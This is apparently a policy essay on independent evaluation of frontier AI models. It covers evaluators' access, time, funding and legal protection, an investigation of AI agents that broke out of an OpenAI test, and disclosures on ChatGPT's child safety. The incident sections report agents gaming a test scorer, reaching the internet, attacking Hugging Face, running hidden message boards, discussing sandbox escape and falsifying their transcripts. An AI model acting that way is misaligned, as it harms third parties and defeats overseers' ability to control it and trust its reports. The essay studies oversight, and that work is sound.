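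METR's worst-case forecast was that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Two months after that date, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, so the bound seems to have held. The comparison is rough, because METR has since changed its set of tasks, and Sol's score depends heavily on how METR treats cheating. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that OpenAI's confidential information was sound, since readers don't know what it was.

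An evaluation can rely on a company's assurances and still be good work. Financial auditors ask managers to confirm facts in writing, but they can also inspect bank records and contracts. METR has come closer to that kind of access at Anthropic. When it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as an internal set of AI research tests. Readers of the public report can't repeat the analysis of that evidence, but they can learn that someone outside the company questioned it.

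### Is access to outputs enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors will miss too much if they have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read answers. Some failures appear only with unusual inputs, which an auditor trying prompts one by one may never find. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. The auditor can also examine activity inside the model, or retrain it slightly to see whether it can do things it had refused to do.

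Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access: documentation, training data, details of deployment and the results of internal tests. The steps of METR's evaluation suggest that such access may matter at least as much as the weights. An evaluator couldn't easily learn from the weights whether the developer had scored the model's reasoning, or what its staff used the model for. METR has evaluated DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone can download, without the company's involvement. But downloading a model doesn't give an evaluator the training data or a record of the company's internal incidents.

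Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the model's design, and lets auditors look for problems before anyone is harmed. It also carries less risk than handing over a company's most valuable asset. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

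Its argument that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice seems too strong. The guarantee fails if the company sells a different checkpoint or adds a filter after the test, and it may fail if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, and the right level of access depends on the claim. One saved conversation is enough to establish that a chatbot gives a child instructions for self-harm, and the tester needs no knowledge of the weights. To support a claim that a model can't do something, or would never sabotage its developer's work, an evaluator also has to rule out poor elicitation and concealment. Similarly, METR writes about GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional test before release can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading the developer's monitoring,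 because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

A company that wants outsiders to confirm that its model is safe has to give them more access than the public has, although public access alone is often enough for critics to prove that a model is unsafe.

### Time, money and legal protection

The senators' claim is partly right. Evaluators can use published information to learn which tests to repeat, which version they have and which evidence to distrust. But they also need permission and resources, which a more detailed system card would not provide.

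Time is the easiest of these to measure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures deserve some caution, though most come with a quotation from the original document.

| Model | Evaluator | Time reported |
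|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

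The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close, and only if it lasted until the day of release. AISI had only three days with Opus 4.6.

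A short access window does more harm when the model calls for a new test than when the evaluator already has a suitable automated one. Apollo had Opus 4.6 for less than two weeks before its launch and decided not to give a formal assessment, because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time. Apollo needed earlier access, which a fuller system card on launch day could not have replaced.

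Evaluators also differ in how much they can spend. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and AISI is part of a government. An academic may have to pay the public price. At $5 per million tokens, one attempt at an AISI-style attack that uses 100 million tokens costs $500. The 80 or so attempts that AISI would have needed to compare its two Mythos checkpoints reliably would cost about $40,000.

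To test safeguards, researchers have to try to get round them, which companies' terms of service commonly forbid. A researcher without a contract therefore risks losing their account and may worry about a lawsuit under computer misuse laws. A better model card doesn't protect them from either. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research and protect the researchers who do it from losing their accounts.

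The need for rules is clearer now that tests can harm people who aren't part of them. In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through the anonymity network Tor, and AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The following week, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which model activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. A promise to protect researchers would therefore need conditions, such as isolating the test and reporting quickly if something escapes. Companies also have a fair reason to be careful about which outside evaluators get a model without filters.

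Governments can cut off access too. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The order lasted until 30 June, though some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 four days earlier. During that time, an academic could not have used either model to check Anthropic's published results. Five senators described the episode in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in federal testing of models, and under what legal authority.

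### Who pays, and who approves the findings

METR takes no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists on that page, it did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it could obtain without asking for access.

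The terms on which METR can publish its findings have varied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue operations of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

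The companies kept other kinds of influence, which METR describes candidly. A company could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public learning of it, until it approved its non-public information for inclusion. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the published report whether a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and withdrawn. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Many careful authors would do the same, but METR says that its need for good relationships affected its judgement calls.

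Recent proposals for standards deal better with methods than with these pressures. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the system tested, the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating, sandbagging and contamination. An evaluator could report all of that without telling readers who paid for the work or approved the text. METR's own proposal covers more of what happens inside the company. An outsider would analyse a developer's internal incidents, judge whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and measure how much AI is speeding up its research. METR would be likely to do that work, so it has an interest in the proposal too, but public documents can't answer these questions.

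A simple improvement would be to publish a short statement of terms with every outside evaluation: who paid for it, how long the evaluator had, what the evaluator could access, what it accepted without checking, and who could block publication. METR's reports already contain most of this. Consumer groups and academics could publish the same statement at no cost to the companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

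In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time while employed by someone else. This arrangement suits problems that can't be settled by examining a model's outputs, because the evaluator can look at records and question staff while the model's weights stay inside the company.

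Short trials suggest that it can work. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack using OpenAI's records. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks at OpenAI doing work similar to the Anthropic trial, with similar results. A customer testing the public product would have had no access to the systems tested in these two trials.

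Working inside a company also makes an evaluator more dependent on it. An evaluator who needs a staff pass to do the job has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than one with an ordinary account, and close colleagues are harder to criticise than a distant company. The value of the September pledges therefore depends on the terms of access. An evaluator whom the company chooses, and can remove at any time, has roughly the independence of a consultant. A fixed period of access and a right to publish after a check for trade secrets would make the role more like an auditor's, although a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily could still decline to renew the arrangement. Illinois has gone further with a law that the Office of Senator Wiener describes as the first in the US to require third-party safety auditors.

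## What could investigators learn about the Hugging Face breach?

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach from inside OpenAI. Nine days after they published, other researchers reported what looked like an earlier episode involving OpenAI's agents. The records OpenAI had supplied barely covered that episode.

The breach happened in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the AI agents apart and offline, but they communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

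The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had found an intruder and suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on 26 August.

Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had had warnings. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports, based on OpenAI's account, that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and going online without permission, but did not understand the implications. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests in July after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents soon set up a message board again.

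### The records OpenAI supplied

METR explains how the investigation worked in its joint report with Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The plan was for two days, but METR kept finding that the records it had were incomplete, and OpenAI kept supplying more. A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

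| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | How complete METR thought the records were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts held a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

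METR tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and METR could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. That result is consistent with a true figure of about 86% to 97%, so METR's estimate seems reasonable.

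However, this method can only find gaps in the record of what the agents did on that board during the dates under investigation. OpenAI had picked most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, so an agent that communicated only elsewhere would probably have been missing from both the transcripts and the check.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the affected service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigators had detailed records for only about seven of the 18 days. They could not investigate the agents' use of message boards since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The scope also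 excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its planned fixes would work.

METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment, which are its usual terms. It could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also let METR quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

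### What the investigators concluded

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The records also changed the explanation of the attack. In August, Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, had summarised OpenAI's early disclosures as saying that the models looked for the test's answers. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Most of them were evidently interested in both. METR also used an AI model to label each agent's main motive. It labelled about 60%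 as mainly seeking information about the scoring program and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records, but METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

This difference affects what OpenAI would need to fix. If agents are stealing answers, a developer can guard the answers better. If they are trying to deceive the scoring program, the developer also has reason to doubt good scores on other tests.

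OpenAI asked METR to consider whether the test contributed to the behaviour, and METR found that it did. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, and agents with impossible tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. This partly explains why agents started the attack, but many continued after recognising that it was outside their task. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

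METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained commands or results that did not match what the agent had run. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than investigators. But the transcripts were METR's main evidence, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, METR would have published without knowing about the falsification.

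### What METR could not verify

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worried that this made its summaries too charitable. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch Sol lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

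Investigating without AI would not have been practical in six days. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including identifying which training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A second team using a different company's model would have been a useful check, because the two models would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

The reports of 26 August also provide only limited confirmation of each other. METR and Redwood wrote theirs together. OpenAI drew partly on their investigation for its own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to verify. In its technical report, for example, OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident. METR thought it likely that OpenAI's cyber filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

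### The posts on a German website

On 4 September, researchers reported that AI agents had used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, as another message board. The agents shared test answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote of nearly 20,000 posts.

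The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents on fairly good but circumstantial evidence. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone could do that on a public page. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, the researchers also linked the activity to infrastructure OpenAI sometimes uses, and saw repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees afterwards. METR's interviews make the attribution more plausible, because several OpenAI researchers had told METR that the models involved in the breach had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

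METR was very unlikely to find the wiki in its transcripts. In Willison's timeline, activity surged on 16 June and stopped on 22 June, four days before the start date that OpenAI set for the investigation. A last burst on 1 and 2 July fell within the official dates, but nearly all the transcripts began later. OpenAI's stated reason for the start date makes sense for an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date to exclude the wiki.

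In a follow-up letter based on the August reports, Casar (2026) writes that agents first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. But Willison describes agents posting on DseWiki from 24 May and leaving test edits on another wiki page on 11 May. If these were OpenAI's agents, either the boundary failed earlier than OpenAI has said or the agents had some permitted way to post online.

A volunteer moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Someone outside OpenAI therefore had the evidence three months before the public learned of it, but apparently had no reason to connect it with an AI company. In August, OpenAI and METR described agents that built secret message boards, and this may have helped others recognise the posts. If it did, that supports the senators' claim that disclosure helps outsiders assess risks, although the timing could be a coincidence.

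Fortune (2026) reports that within a week the same researchers, known as the Nightingale collective, had identified more websites where agents "seemingly built by OpenAI" had acted without permission. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers continuing the search. These later attributions deserve more caution because people looking for rogue agents may mistake ordinary automated spam for them.

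### What members of Congress alleged, and what OpenAI answered

In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Blumenthal alleged that the company had dictated the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation, given the investigators data from only one week and limited their access in other ways. He attributed these claims to The New York Times, not to a Senate inquiry.

METR's own account supports much of it. OpenAI set the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from one week, though the official period was longer. Greenblatt (2026) gives the shorter period in a summary with the same title, so the investigators did not describe it consistently. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the main research model, which OpenAI says it had also closed to its own researchers. But METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming and provided more data several times. OpenAI did not supply the broadest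 set of data METR proposed on 3 August, saying it would take too long, but later supplied most of a narrower set.

Blumenthal's description of the agents is less reliable. Citing METR's report, he wrote that some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. In the experiments the report describes, agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to learn more about the scorer, not to act as decoys. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans.

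Casar and 28 colleagues had asked OpenAI on 10 August to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August that it was building "automated shutdown capabilities", would monitor its agents more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It did not provide the logs. Casar called the reply insufficient and objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

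OpenAI would have good reason to withhold some of the logs, since they contain working attack methods and probably information about Hugging Face's systems. That reason applies less to other things Casar requested, such as the number of times OpenAI's models had gone online without authorisation, or the instructions and incentives it had given the agents. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive also asked for details of the hack to be released to the industry for study.

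Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September, writing that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been reckless to continue testing after it detected rogue behaviour. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Casar had set a new deadline of 15 September, and Blumenthal one of 24 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI met any of these deadlines. The evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness includes dates that OpenAI itself published, so even a redacted report gave him something specific to ask about.

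### Which findings needed OpenAI's records

The table sorts the main findings and claims by how the public could learn of them. "Outside only" means the public learned of something without OpenAI's help, although OpenAI may have had records of it.

| Finding or claim | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Company records only | The messages and transcripts were on OpenAI's systems |
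| The agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Company records only | METR needed their unedited reasoning |
| Some agents falsified their transcripts | Company records only | METR needed a nearly complete set of transcripts |
| An intruder had entered Hugging Face's systems | Outside only | Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced it five days before OpenAI acknowledged its own role |
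| Agents posted thousands of messages on a German wiki | Outside only | The posts were public, and OpenAI had not disclosed them |
| OpenAI's agents wrote those posts | Unverified | The published evidence is circumstantial |
| OpenAI's product safeguards would have caught the attack | Unverified | OpenAI argues this, but METR did not test it |
| Earlier tests produced cases of disconnected monitoring | Unverified | Reuters reported it, and Casar writes that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied it |
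| How often OpenAI's models have escaped their limits | Unverified | Casar writes that OpenAI has given no count |

Outsiders could discover that something had happened, but they needed OpenAI's records to learn how many agents took part and why. The records were less useful for finding other incidents, because OpenAI chose which weeks they covered. Letting investigators choose the dates would remove much of that problem. So would a list of known incidents, even without transcripts, because METR or Congress could then request the records of any that looked serious.

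This case is a poor guide to others. OpenAI opened its records after another company had publicly reported a break-in, and it might share much less when nobody outside knows that anything is wrong. The agents also left messages on public pages, where volunteers could find them, but outsiders would have no such evidence if an agent misbehaved entirely inside a company's network.

The breach also happened during testing, and the main model was never meant for the public, so the companies' promises to report on released models did not cover it. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the senators' concern, because OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July, the day after the agents set up their main message board. No safety report published that morning could have described the attack. A report that had to list earlier incidents could have mentioned the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, but only if they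 had recognised its importance by then.

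## Do these disclosures help families and other consumers?

A parent or school choosing a chatbot needs to know how it responds to talk of self-harm, how often its safeguards fail, whether they hold up in a long conversation, what changes for minors, and what happens to personal information. An investigation of a break-in is of little use to them.

Many families face this choice. In a Common Sense Media survey that the privacy group EPIC and 14 other organisations cited to the US Senate (EPIC, 2026), 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about one in eleven of the children who used AI, said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

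### What a parent can find out

The table compares what OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT with what a parent would still need to know.

| Question | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How does it respond to talk of self-harm? | Scores on deliberately hard tests | The failure rate with real users |
| Do safeguards hold up in long conversations? | The share of responses that followed its policies in simulations | The share of conversations with at least one serious failure |
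| What changes for minors? | A list of teen settings, and rules for how the model should treat under-18s | How many teenagers get the adult version by mistake |
| What happens to personal information? | Some of the data it uses to guess ages, and who reviews flagged chats | An account of this in the same place as the safety results |
| How often do safeguards fail? | Percentage reductions in failures | The rate before the reduction |

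Parents have to consult several sources to learn how a company handles personal information. OpenAI estimates a user's age partly from activity times and conversation topics, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes OpenAI's head of youth and families as saying that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. A stranger may read a teenager's private messages before the family hears about them. This review may be a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but many families would want to know about it. Companies usually explain in a privacy policy how long they keep chats and whether they train on them, so a parent who read only the system card could miss this information.

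No one has established comparable test scores and failure rates for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. In 2025, Torney ranked companies by how much they cooperated with Common Sense Media's risk assessments. He put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the top group and both companion apps in the bottom one. This is one organisation's experience from a year ago, but it suggests that outside evaluators got the least help with the products designed for emotional attachment.

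Character.AI said in 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, so a parent would mainly need to know how often its age check fails. Replika's maker, Luka, has promoted its app for long-term relationships, while OpenAI treats exclusive attachment to a chatbot, at the expense of real relationships, as a warning sign. Anyone designing a standard measure of emotional reliance would have to decide how much attachment is too much, and Luka might reasonably set that limit differently from OpenAI.

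### Turning a percentage into people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week, but gave no head counts. Platformer calculated the head counts for 800 million weekly users. The table also gives head counts for the 900 million weekly users in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and the one billion in its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

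| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | At 800 million | At 900 million | At 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.5 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.5 million |

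The last two columns assume the rates haven't changed since October 2025. No newer rates seem to be public, and NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used an October 2025 rate in August. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

The numbers depend heavily on OpenAI's definitions. The suicide row counts people who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, so it can leave out a teenager who only hints at wanting to die. OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but a reader can't convert one figure into the other.

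The software that detects these conversations also makes mistakes, and because the conversations are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users have such a conversation. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 900 real cases and 999 false ones. The company would report a rate of 0.19% when the true rate was 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but the post doesn't give its detector's error rates.

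OpenAI estimates that 65% fewer responses about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards after its October 2025 update, but its post doesn't give the starting rate. Without that rate, readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still responds poorly, even if they know exactly how many people are in distress. If 1.2 million people a week each get one relevant response, a starting rate of 10% would fall to 3.5%, or 42,000 poor responses a week, while a starting rate of 1% would fall to 0.35%, or 4,200. The estimate also counts every response that does "not fully comply" with the desired behaviour, which could cover anything from an omitted helpline to a dangerous instruction.

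The test scores can't fill this gap, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being hard. In the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI explains that it built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. That choice puts the old model at a disadvantage, in the same way that students retested only on the questions they got wrong would probably improve a little by luck. The published figures fit this explanation:

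| Subject | Fall in failures on the hard test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

For the two subjects with new tests, the improvement looks larger on the tests than in real use, while for self-harm it looks about the same in both. The real-use estimates are probably the better guide for families, although only OpenAI can check them. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed 71–77% of the time, so whether some responses count as failures is also open to dispute.

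### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its protections could break down and said it was working to keep them reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI has since reported that newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

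If each response had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. A parent could easily misread the 99% figure as meaning that one conversation in a hundred goes wrong. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would put the share of such conversations with a failure below 63%, and many failures may be minor. OpenAI could clear this up by also reporting the share of conversations with a serious failure.

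Some people talk to a chatbot for far longer than 100 responses. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which her mother shared with NPR. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She was 29, so protections for teenagers would not have applied to her.

### Independent tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections and learning tools for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had just run a full set of tests on ChatGPT. After the launch, it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It tested more than 4,000 prompts and published its results on 7 October, rating the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

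The detailed results are more mixed than the rating. ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and it refused explicit sexual role-play, as Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, and the institute report. It did worse at sending teenagers to get help. The institute wrote 390 mental health prompts, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis response. Engadget gives the results for those 201:

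| What ChatGPT did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
| Mentioned a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Told the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

If ChatGPT answered each prompt once, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the hotline gap only about 3% of the time. The decline is therefore probably real, but the teen settings may not have caused it. OpenAI also updated its GPT-5.6 models in August, so comparing July with September can't separate the effects of the two changes. Testing adult accounts in the same weeks would have helped, as would a record from OpenAI of which model answered each prompt.

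OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. Both claims could be true, because more teenagers using ChatGPT could raise the number of displays even if it offered a hotline in a smaller share of the conversations that needed one. OpenAI would have to publish that share to answer the institute, but Fried's report of the reply contains no figures.

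The dispute over parental alerts also depends on facts that OpenAI holds. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account got an alert. OpenAI said linking can take several hours and much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute confirmed before testing that the teen features were fully launched, but some pairs of accounts may still not have finished linking. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the institute concedes that only some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, but says none of them produced a timely alert.

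The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts were ready. If twelve were, the lack of alerts makes it unlikely that the system catches more than about 26% of such conversations. If only four were, it could catch as many as 60%. OpenAI presumably knows when each link became active, so it could settle this by releasing the times. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts on the night they become worried may get no alerts for several hours. OpenAI had said it aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, and many parents would not expect the extra wait.

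The two sides also disagree about age detection. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI promises to move users to the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if "they state their age is between 13 and 17". The institute's testers registered as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age but never moved them to the teen version over many days of testing. OpenAI says that its system deliberately relies on several signals and that the move can take up to two weeks. A family would learn more from knowing what share of 13-year-olds still use the adult version after two weeks, and what share of adults are wrongly moved to the teen version.

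The institute gets some of its money from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, but that doesn't seem to have softened its verdict. Common Sense Media also campaigns for laws on children and AI, which gives it an interest in finding problems. Publishing the prompts, the full responses and the psychiatrists' ratings would let others check its judgement.

### Other tests

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions rated riskiest and always answered the safest ones, but none of the three reliably distinguished the levels of risk in between. The repetition makes this a good test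 of consistency, but the researchers asked each question on its own, so they could not detect safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Ryan Brewster and colleagues presented 25 chatbots, including companion apps and general assistants, with simulated adolescent health emergencies. The companion apps responded appropriately much less often than the general assistants. A parent could use that result even though it doesn't show why the companion apps did worse. To find out, researchers would need to know which model each app used, what instructions its characters had and which filters were on.

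Newer studies suggest that ChatGPT has improved for some users. Digital Trends reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings are compatible with the institute's, because a model can become less flattering and also offer hotline numbers less often.

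Torney told the Senate that Common Sense Media's assessments technically violate the terms of almost every major platform it tests. OpenAI's terms at the time prohibited "unsolicited safety testing".

### Is a safety report like a nutrition label?

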